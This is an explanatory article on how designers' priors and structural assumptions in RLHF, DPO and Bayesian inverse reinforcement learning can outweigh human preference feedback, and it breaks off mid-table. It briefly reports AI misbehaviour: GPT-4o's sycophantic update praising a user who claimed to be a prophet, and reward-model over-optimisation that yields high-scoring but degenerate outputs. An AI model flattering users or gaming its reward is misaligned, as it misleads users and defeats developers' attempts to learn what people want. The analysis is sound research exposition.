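# When designer-supplied priors override what human feedback says

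## How designers' assumptions and human feedback are combined

Developers often want an AI system to do what people want but can't write down what that is. So they ask people to judge examples of the system's behaviour, then fit a model of human preferences to the judgments. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that many reward functions (rules that score each possible behaviour) agree with the same human choices but disagree about behaviour that nobody judged. Choosing among them is arbitrary without further information. Designers supply that information, sometimes on purpose and sometimes just through the way they build the system. A learning system's prior is what it assumes before it sees any feedback, and its posterior is what it believes after updating the prior on that feedback.

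Good assumptions greatly reduce the amount of human feedback needed to learn a reward. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, added assumptions about the structure of the reward as soft constraints, which penalize violations rather than forbid them, and needed half as much feedback. But an assumption strong enough to fill the gaps in people's feedback can also outweigh the feedback they did give.

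Suppose the designers of an assistant assume that users prefer short answers, but users shown pairs of answers, one short and one long, choose the longer one 70% of the time. Should the assistant write short answers or long ones? The 70% is invented but plausible. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people comparing two outputs chose the better one 66.9% of the time, and the better one was nearly always the longer one. The preference for length was much weaker in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average.

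### From choices to rewards

A reward function for an assistant takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$, higher for better responses. One way to find it is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Developers of language models mostly use pairwise comparisons instead, in which a person picks one of two responses to the same prompt. The practical reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

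Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The rationality coefficient $\kappa$ is the designers' assumption about how closely people's choices follow their reward. At $\kappa = 0$, choices are random and carry no information, while at a very large $\kappa$ people almost never pick the worse response. Most work on language models omits $\kappa$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. A response is then preferred 50% of the time if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% if its reward is higher by 2. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several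 earlier results in which modeling people's uncertainty or mistakes more accurately led to better estimates of their reward.

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another, but not whether either is good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data may be incorrect, since both answers may be wrong.

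### Weighing an assumption against evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact way to combine a prior with evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Let $A$ and $B$ be two rival hypotheses, say "users prefer long answers" and "users prefer short answers", and let $D$ be the feedback. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds. The right side contains the prior log-odds and the strength of the evidence, which depends on how much more probable the feedback is under one hypothesis than the other. Base-2 logarithms give these quantities in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. Natural logarithms give them in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

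Because the rule is a sum, a piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prior, but whether it changes the conclusion depends on the prior. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, illustrates this with HIV screening in a population where about 1 person in 100,000 has the virus. A positive result is about 500 times more probable for someone who has HIV than for someone who does not. Because the prior is so low, one positive result raises the odds of infection only to about 1 to 200, so the person is still very probably uninfected. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first, would bring the odds to 5 to 2 in favour of infection.

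### The steps of RLHF

Language-model developers apply these ideas through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, which means it had already learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing.

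OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate example responses, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). By Lambert's summary this took roughly 10,000 examples. Next, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons, covering about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is usually a language model too, with an added output layer that returns a single score. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss

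$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other's, so this is simply the Bradley–Terry model fitted to data.

In the last step, the SFT model generated responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable. A reward model only approximates what people like, so optimising too hard against it produces responses that score well but read badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. To limit this, OpenAI added a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

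That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and this distribution is its policy, $\pi$. The fixed model that training starts from supplies the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

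The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, a new policy that gives each 50% has a divergence of 0.51 nats, and one that swaps the original probabilities has a divergence of 1.76 nats. The divergence grows fastest when the new policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy makes rare.

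RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient, $\beta$, sets how strongly the assistant is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Some papers also use $\beta$ for $\kappa$, which is a different quantity. A large KL coefficient keeps the assistant close to where it began, and a small one lets the reward model's scores dominate. According to Lambert, the KL penalty was still the most popular tool of its kind in 2026.

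*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, which skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the best policy under the objective above has a known form, the reference policy reweighted by reward, so a policy's own probabilities imply a reward. DPO trains directly on comparisons with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

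The first term measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the reference policy, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first term rises relative to the second. DPO removes a stage but keeps the assumption. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint remains in the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. RLHF, DPO and related methods are collectively called preference optimisation.

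Developers have added a lot to this recipe since 2022. Lambert describes pipelines with many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In these pipelines, the preference data often come from other AI models. Preference optimisation is now one stage among several, and it mainly affects style and subtler preferences, including whether people like short or long answers.

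### Three ways an assumption enters

Designers can build in an assumption as a prior probability, so that the system treats a possibility as improbable but not impossible. For example, the assistant's designers might set the odds at 50 to 1 against users preferring long answers. Each time a user chooses a long answer over a short one, those odds shrink, and enough such choices will tip them in favor of long answers.

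Assumptions can also exclude a possibility entirely. The set of reward functions that a system can consider is its hypothesis space, and a limit on that set, or on the possible models of human choice, is a structural assumption. If the designers only allow reward functions in which extra length lowers the score, "users prefer long answers" has probability zero, or log-odds of minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can change that. A coin example shows how excluding a possibility differs from weighting it. A stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. Someone who initially thought each coin was equally likely to be picked would now give the two-headed coin an 80% chance, but someone who was certain that the stranger had picked a fair coin would still give it no chance, even after three thousand heads. Statisticians call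 a model misspecified when the truth lies outside what it allows.

Some exclusions are easy to overlook because they come with standard tools such as the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that a single reward determines human preference, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no set of scores can reproduce the pattern. A single pooled score also hides differences between people. It is the same whether every user picks the longer answer 70% of the time or 70% of users always pick it and the rest never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many people's comparisons produces a score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model, rather than a neutral "human preference".

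The remaining route is the model that training starts from. Developers almost always build assistants and reward models from a pretrained model, which Lambert calls a strong prior. Its leanings come from its training text, and no one may have chosen them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model rated variants of "Freedom" highest. A developer who picks Gemma for its size or benchmark results also gets its leaning, probably without knowing it. Similarly, if an assistant's SFT examples happened to be short, the reference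 policy would make long answers rare, even though no one had taken a view on length.

These routes overlap. A KL penalty turns a starting point into something like a weight, with $\beta$ setting its strength, and an extreme enough weight works in practice as an exclusion.

### What counts as an override

An override occurs when an outcome contradicts the relevant feedback but would have followed it under a different reasonable prior. The outcome may be a posterior belief, a reward model's scores or an assistant's behaviour.

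The feedback must be relevant because a prior has to decide whatever the feedback leaves open. If users only ever compared answers about cooking, an assistant that gives short answers about tax law is not obviously contradicting anyone. The requirement that a different reasonable prior would have changed the result separates overrides from other failures. If an assistant ignores users' choices because of a bug, or because the optimiser exploited a flaw in the reward model, changing the prior would not help. The alternative prior must be reasonable because a sufficiently extreme one could reverse almost any result. What counts as reasonable is open to dispute, but an even prior, or one that another competent team might have used, is a natural comparison. The assistant's short answers are therefore an override if users' choices favoured long ones and the same choices would have produced long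 answers had the designers started with no view about length.

A prior can rightly override evidence, as the HIV prior does when it outweighs a positive test. Overriding people's feedback is a mistake only when the feedback was right about what they want. Often it isn't, which is the argument for holding some priors strongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that labellers judge preferences under time pressure and in a particular cultural context, that two sensible people may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer.

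Some errors in human feedback are systematic, and collecting more of the same feedback entrenches them. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to support and too little to accuracy. People can also give dishonest feedback. According to the economics survey, standard reward learning can give groups with different preferences an incentive to report strategically. For example, someone who wants slightly longer answers than average might do best by always voting for the longest.

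It is hard to decide whether to correct for people's preference for longer answers. In clinical questions, that preference seems a poor guide: *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with worse results on the safety-critical parts of the assessment. But a designer who removes the effect of length is also making an assumption. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove it, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers for good reasons and sometimes ask for them. *JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality by regenerating weaker outputs until they were longer than the excellent ones, then asking 12 of the original annotators to judge the pairs again. This did not isolate a bias towards length, because the longer versions may also have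 contained more useful analysis.

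## Prior probabilities over rewards when feedback is sparse

In the simplest case of a prior outweighing feedback, the designers write the prior down as probabilities. The standard method for this comes from Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that computes a probability for each reward function instead of choosing one, because several may fit an expert's behaviour. In one of their examples, the expert keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three states, so a high reward in any of the three would explain the choice.

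### From a prior to behaviour

The designers start by choosing a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions. They then need a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if $R$ were the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, follows a fixed policy, and takes better actions more often. In the notation of Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with $\kappa$ for the rationality coefficient, the likelihood of a set $D$ of observed choices is

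$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{\kappa Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\kappa Q^*(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over every action $b$ the expert could have taken. If there are only two actions and nothing happens afterwards, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

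Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, up to a constant. The posterior rarely has a neat formula, so Ramachandran and Amir use a random walk to sample many reward functions from it and then average them.

The last step is to choose a policy. The policy with the lowest expected loss is provably the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. Its value under the mean reward therefore equals its average value over the possible rewards. As a result, a hypothesis with a modest probability may shift the mean slightly without changing what the system does.

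### Five comparisons against odds of 99 to 1

Suppose the designers of the assistant consider only two hypotheses. Under "short", a user picks the longer of two answers with probability 0.3, and under "long" with probability 0.7. At $\kappa = 1$, this means the longer answer's reward is lower or higher by 0.85. The designers set the prior odds at 99 to 1 in favour of "short". Five users then each compare a pair, and four pick the longer answer. The likelihood ratio is

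$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{long})}{P(D \mid \text{short})} = \frac{0.7^4 \times 0.3}{0.3^4 \times 0.7} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

Four votes favor the longer answer and one favors the shorter, a net of three for the longer. These votes reduce the odds for "short" from 99 to 1 to about 7.8 to 1, so the system still gives "short" a probability of 89%. The posterior mean reward for the extra length is −0.65, so the assistant writes short answers.

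| Users picking the longer answer | P(short), prior 99 to 1 | P(short), even prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98% | 30% |
| 4 of 5 | 89% | 7% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1% |

With an even prior, the same four votes would have produced long answers, so the prior overrode the feedback. No result from five comparisons could have changed the assistant's behaviour, because overcoming the prior takes six more votes for long answers than against them.

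Whether the assistant is wrong to write short answers depends on where the 99% prior came from. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 groups of users really do prefer short answers. If five people from each group compare a pair, about 281 of the short-preferring groups and 36 of the long-preferring groups will cast exactly four votes for the longer answer by chance. So about 89% of the groups that vote this way prefer short answers, and the assistant is right to discount the votes. If the 99% was just a designer's hunch, the arithmetic is the same but the 89% means very little.

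A more cautious decision rule would help somewhat. Brown and Niekum sample rewards from the posterior and estimate how much a policy could lose in a near-worst case, rather than on average. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients and asks for more demonstrations if that loss could be too large. At a 95% level, the assistant's 11% chance of being wrong would count, and it could ask more users before settling on short answers. Before the votes came in, that chance was 1%, and the test would not have flagged it. A strong enough prior could have the same effect even after the votes, because the estimate comes from the posterior.

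### What the usual priors assume

Real systems use a continuous range of rewards rather than two hypotheses. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for designers who are "completely agnostic", which makes every reward between a minimum and a maximum equally probable. A uniform prior still assumes quite a lot, because if the reward difference between two answers is uniform from −10 to 10, the prior probability is 78% that people would choose the same answer more than 90% of the time (at $\kappa = 1$).

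A Gaussian prior centred on zero assumes that most rewards are negligible. A Laplacian prior assumes something similar but has a sharper peak and allows more large exceptions. If the assistant's designers put a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on the reward for extra length, the four-to-one vote gives a most probable value of 0.68, whereas the value that fits the votes exactly is 1.39. The predicted share of users who pick the longer answer drops from 80% to 66%, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 it drops to just over 50%. With a single feature, a zero-centred prior can shrink the reward implied by the votes but never change its sign. The designers can change the sign only by centring the prior somewhere other than zero. A centre of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a most probable value of −0.48, so the assistant writes short answers.

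"Uninformed" priors can also make bad predictions. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) used a Gaussian centred on zero to predict which form of transport Swiss travellers would choose, before seeing any of their choices. The prior was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing. Averaging over such a prior favours options with extreme attributes, such as a very long journey or a very low fare.

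For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But the formula they give is symmetric, so it makes high and low rewards equally likely. Other Beta distributions peak in the middle instead. *LLM-Prior* (2025) uses a language model to turn statements of belief into Beta priors, and one "quite confident" statement about a coin became Beta(5,5). This prior affects the most probable value as much as eight imaginary tosses, four of them heads, would. When 80% of the real tosses came up heads, the posterior peaked at 67%.

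Methods with no stated prior may still have one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's 2000 inverse reinforcement learning algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Anyone who used the algorithm was therefore implicitly assuming that most rewards are close to zero.

Ramachandran and Amir tested how much the choice of prior matters, using simulated adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards. A prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards recovered the true rewards much better than uniform or Gaussian priors did. But they had chosen that prior to suit the games, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a badly chosen prior can do. Ten years later, Brown and Niekum still assumed a uniform prior and left the effect of alternatives to future work.

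### Influence that more feedback never removes

Enough votes would override the assistant's 99-to-1 prior. But a prior's influence is permanent on any part of the reward that the feedback carries no information about. Suppose the reward depends on an answer's length and on whether it cites sources, and in every pair that users compare, either both answers cite sources or neither does. The weight on citations then cancels out of every comparison. If the prior treated the two weights as independent, the posterior for the citation weight stays equal to its prior, however many comparisons users make. If the prior linked them, votes about length will shift the estimate of the citation weight, but only through the link the designers assumed.

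Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. If longer answers are always more detailed, the votes show only the combined value of length and detail. Suppose that value is 1, and the designers gave both weights Gaussian priors centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for detail and 0.25 for length. The posterior means will be 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for length, purely because of those variances. This split starts to matter when the assistant can write long but empty answers, because the prior then determines how they score.

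Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of feedback leaves open even when there is an infinite amount of it. They group together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. Feedback can identify the right group but can't choose within it. For two rewards $R$ and $R'$ in the same group, the likelihoods are equal, so

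$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R' \mid D)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

The reward is then only partially identifiable. For instance, if people compare complete runs of behaviour, no amount of data can distinguish $R$ from

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $\Phi$ gives each state an arbitrary number, with the same number for every starting state. Whatever the system gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving, so every run's total changes by the same amount. Rewards for situations the system can never reach are also left open.

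This is often not very worrying. Skalse and colleagues show that, for most kinds of feedback, every reward in the group leads to the same optimal behaviour as long as the environment stays the same, so the prior's choice among them doesn't change that behaviour. The choice can matter when the environment changes. They prove that if a system learns from demonstrations in one environment and then acts in another, the learned reward can take any value wherever the two environments work differently. The proof requires rewards that depend on which state comes next, and simpler rewards are less exposed to this problem. The prior doesn't override feedback in such cases, because the feedback never covered them, but users may not know that.

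Skalse and colleagues also assume that people choose exactly as the model predicts. In their analysis, noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference in reward is. If people's mistakes follow a different pattern from the model's, that extra information is spurious.

### Why simplicity can't separate preferences from biases

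Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a neutral rule, such as preferring the simplest reward that explains the behaviour, can't replace designers' hunches if we don't already know how rational a person is. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

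They then ask whether simplicity would rule out the absurd combinations, measuring it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each one. They construct three that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
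- The person values *not* doing what they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

Any sensible explanation also has a version in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. It produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. Its predictions depend only on $\kappa$ times the difference in reward, so users who like long answers and usually choose what they like look identical to users who hate long answers and usually choose what they hate. Developers rule out the second case by assuming that $\kappa$ is positive.

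More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Asking people what they want helps only if we assume something about how their statements relate to their preferences.

The argument has some weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Their claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported mainly by how intricate human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them. Developers of assistants don't seriously worry that users choose perversely, so the most dramatic cases are easy to exclude.

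Ordinary cases are harder. Sensible people disagree about whether users pick longer answers because they want more information or because length makes an answer look authoritative, and the choices alone can't settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own result by arguing that people do manage to judge each other's preferences, and often agree, so people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set will be enough, so their remedy for a bad prior over people's preferences is a better prior.

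Priors help when feedback is sparse. If two users compare answers and both pick the longer one, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, which would mean that nobody ever picks the shorter answer. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 on that difference lowers the predicted chance of picking the longer answer from 100% to 66%. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) argue in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that without a prior, a few data points can steer a learner away from the truth. Partial identifiability and the Armstrong–Mindermann result are reasons to care where a prior comes from, but not to do without one.

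### Priors supplied by language models

Designers can estimate a prior from other people's past choices, but a new product has none. Several groups have recently used a language model instead. In *Agentic-Priors*, the model estimates a person's trade-offs from a description of them, in familiar units such as how many Swiss francs they would pay to save an hour of travel. Arcanjo and colleagues convert these estimates into the mean of a Gaussian prior, then update it on the person's real choices.

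Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, the language model's prior predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than the uninformed prior. The largest gains somewhat overstate its advantage, since they came on the two datasets where the uninformed prior did worse than guessing. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it was as useful as surveying roughly 6 to 40 people.

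The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were much worse. When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range around each number, the ranges were so narrow that people's choices barely changed the posterior. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold, and eventually used a fixed width of their own. I think this is the most important result on priors overriding feedback, because a designer who trusted those ranges would have built a system that largely ignored its users' choices.

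Even with the wider prior, a badly placed centre made predictions worse. For Chinese car buyers, the model's prior picked the right car more often than the uninformed prior but had a worse log-loss (1.150 against 1.100), so it was too confident when wrong. An older model, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large sums of money, and its prior had a worse log-loss than the uninformed one on two of the three datasets where it was tested.

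In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate survey answers about vaccines, immigration and holidays. They flipped some of these answers to make the prior less accurate, then trained a recommender on them before using it with real respondents. The recommender suggests an option and updates on whether the person chose it. Where the model's preferences resembled people's, training on the simulated answers helped when up to about 30% were flipped, stopped helping around 40%, and hurt beyond 50%. This is roughly what one would expect, since flipping a share $p$ of the answers multiplies the signal by $1-2p$, which leaves a fifth of it at 40% and reverses it past 50%.

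Systematic differences between the model's preferences and people's are harder to handle than random errors. With such differences, the recommender could do worse than one with no prior, even when no answers were flipped. In the paper's analysis, the damage depends on the distance between the prior and the truth, weighted by how much simulated data went into the prior. Generating more simulated answers from a biased model therefore makes things worse, because it gives the same error more weight.

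Evidence from ordinary regression, which predicts things like house prices rather than rewards, suggests that designers could not fix this by asking several models and averaging their answers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) found that errors in the priors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and treating them as independent made the prior far too confident. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave each feature's overall association with the outcome, rather than its effect with the other features held fixed. A model asked how much users value length might likewise include the value of the detail that longer responses usually contain.

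On 18 outside datasets, the language model's prior clearly helped on six and made predictions more than 5% worse on four, including one where they were 57% worse. Zou and Liu also find that, in the simplest case, a prior whose centre is off by $\delta$ and whose standard deviation is $\tau$ beats having no prior at every sample size as long as $\delta^2 \le 2\tau^2$. If the error exceeds about $1.4\tau$, the prior helps only while data are scarce. Estimating the prior's width from the data cut the harm from a wrong centre about four-fold in one test, though the size of the benefit depended on which default prior they used for comparison.

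Language models can also be used to identify which features matter, instead of how much. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marked which of 19 measurements of the scene were relevant, and the robot needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than with earlier methods. During training, the learned reward was penalised for changing when an irrelevant measurement changed, so strong enough evidence from the demonstrations could still overcome a wrong mark. If the irrelevant measurements were set to zero instead, and the language model wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the robot couldn't learn to avoid the laptop however many demonstrations it saw.

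## Structural assumptions that more feedback cannot correct

If the designers of a robot set a laptop's position to zero in its inputs, they give every reward that depends on the laptop's position a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood, so it stays zero whatever feedback the robot gets. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Designers will find the rule hard to follow in reward learning, because they can't put even a small probability on something their model can't express.

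### Growing certainty in a wrong answer

When the truth has probability zero, the posterior still has to settle somewhere. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of the feedback and $P_\theta$ the distribution that an allowed hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. After $n$ independent pieces of feedback, two allowed hypotheses compare as follows:

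$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid D)}{P(\theta_2 \mid D)} \;\longrightarrow\; D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta_2}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_{\theta_1})$$

The prior odds add a fixed amount to the log-odds, and dividing by $n$ shrinks that amount to nothing. What remains is the average evidence per piece of feedback, which favours whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth in KL divergence. The odds for the closer hypothesis grow exponentially even if both are false, so the posterior ends up on the set

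$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

Suppose the assistant's designers allow only two hypotheses, that users pick the longer answer 30% of the time or 45% of the time, but users actually pick it 70% of the time. After 50 votes, 35 of them for the longer answer, odds that started even are about 39,000 to 1 in favour of 45%. The assistant writes short answers, because users prefer them under both hypotheses. The mistake can't be detected from the posterior, since a system that had found the true rate would be just as certain.

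Berk showed that $\Theta^*$ can contain several hypotheses and that the posterior may never settle on one of them. If users are indifferent to length but the designers allow only a 30% or 70% chance of preferring the longer response, the two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. The log-odds between them then follow a random walk, so the posterior can put nearly all its probability on one hypothesis and later on the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates near the closest allowed distribution in much more flexible models. Their proof requires the prior to put enough probability near that distribution and limits the model's complexity.

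### A missing reward feature

Suppose users want answers with sources and don't care about length, but sourced answers tend to be longer. The only feature in the designers' reward function is which of two answers is longer. Users pick a sourced answer over an unsourced one 90% of the time, and otherwise choose at random.

| Which answer has sources | Share of pairs | Users pick the longer answer | Length-only model's prediction |
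|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Only the shorter one | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Both or neither | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The best-fitting reward for length is 0.85. With a broad prior, the posterior standard deviation falls from about 0.22 after 100 votes to 0.02 after 10,000, so more feedback strengthens the false conclusion that users want length. Given a choice between a long answer without sources and a short answer with them, the assistant picks the long one, though 90% of users would prefer the short one.

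This is an override because the votes contained the information needed to correct the model, which had no feature for sources and so could not represent it. One pair in ten offered a choice between a shorter answer with sources and a longer one without, and users mostly chose the shorter one. If the designers had included sources as a feature, the same votes would have produced a reward of 2.2 for sources and zero for length. The earlier example was different because both answers in every pair cited sources or neither did, so the feedback carried no information about citations.

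Ordinary checks might miss the problem, because always guessing the longer answer predicts 70% of users' choices and even a perfect model could predict only 78%. The problem gets worse once the assistant optimises the reward, because padding an answer is easier than finding sources for it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this by splitting a learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that correlated with it in the preference data. In one of its examples, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

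Collecting votes on the new answers doesn't reliably help either. If both answers in a pair are equally long, the length-only model predicts an even split regardless of which has sources, so the votes don't change its estimate. If the new pairs compare long, padded answers with short, sourced ones, the estimate will fall and the assistant may start writing short answers, which changes the next batch of comparisons. Berk's analysis assumes a fixed source of data, so it doesn't cover this case. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect what they observe, and note that the learners' behaviour sometimes never settles.

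Wrong assumptions about a feature can also be harmless. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tested a method in which one learner has to infer another's reward. Fixing the weights of three features at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, did almost no harm. But the data contained the least information about these features, and the method was already suppressing them. The length-only model fails because the missing feature matters a lot to users and is correlated with one that the designers included. People's choices then look noisier than they are, which is why some systems estimate $\kappa$ to detect missing features. The false certainty can also lead a system to overrule someone who directly asks for a short answer.

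### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

A choice is informative only relative to its alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet on the shelf that held more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

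The denominator of the likelihood formula in the previous section sums over every option the person could have taken, so its value depends on which options the designers assume were available. If the person chooses something outside the assumed set, the system can detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues study the harder case, in which the choice is in the assumed set but the set is still wrong. They sort these errors by whether the set leaves out real options, adds ones the person didn't have, or does both, and by whether the best option was available to the person.

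The experiments tested each class of error in four simulated grids, where a robot must reach a goal and may cross lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration they could from a set of options, and the robot used it to update a uniform prior over rewards, once assuming the correct set and once assuming a wrong one. Regret is how much true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set, so negative regret means the error helped.

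| Class | Error in the assumed options | Best option really available? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds imaginary ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
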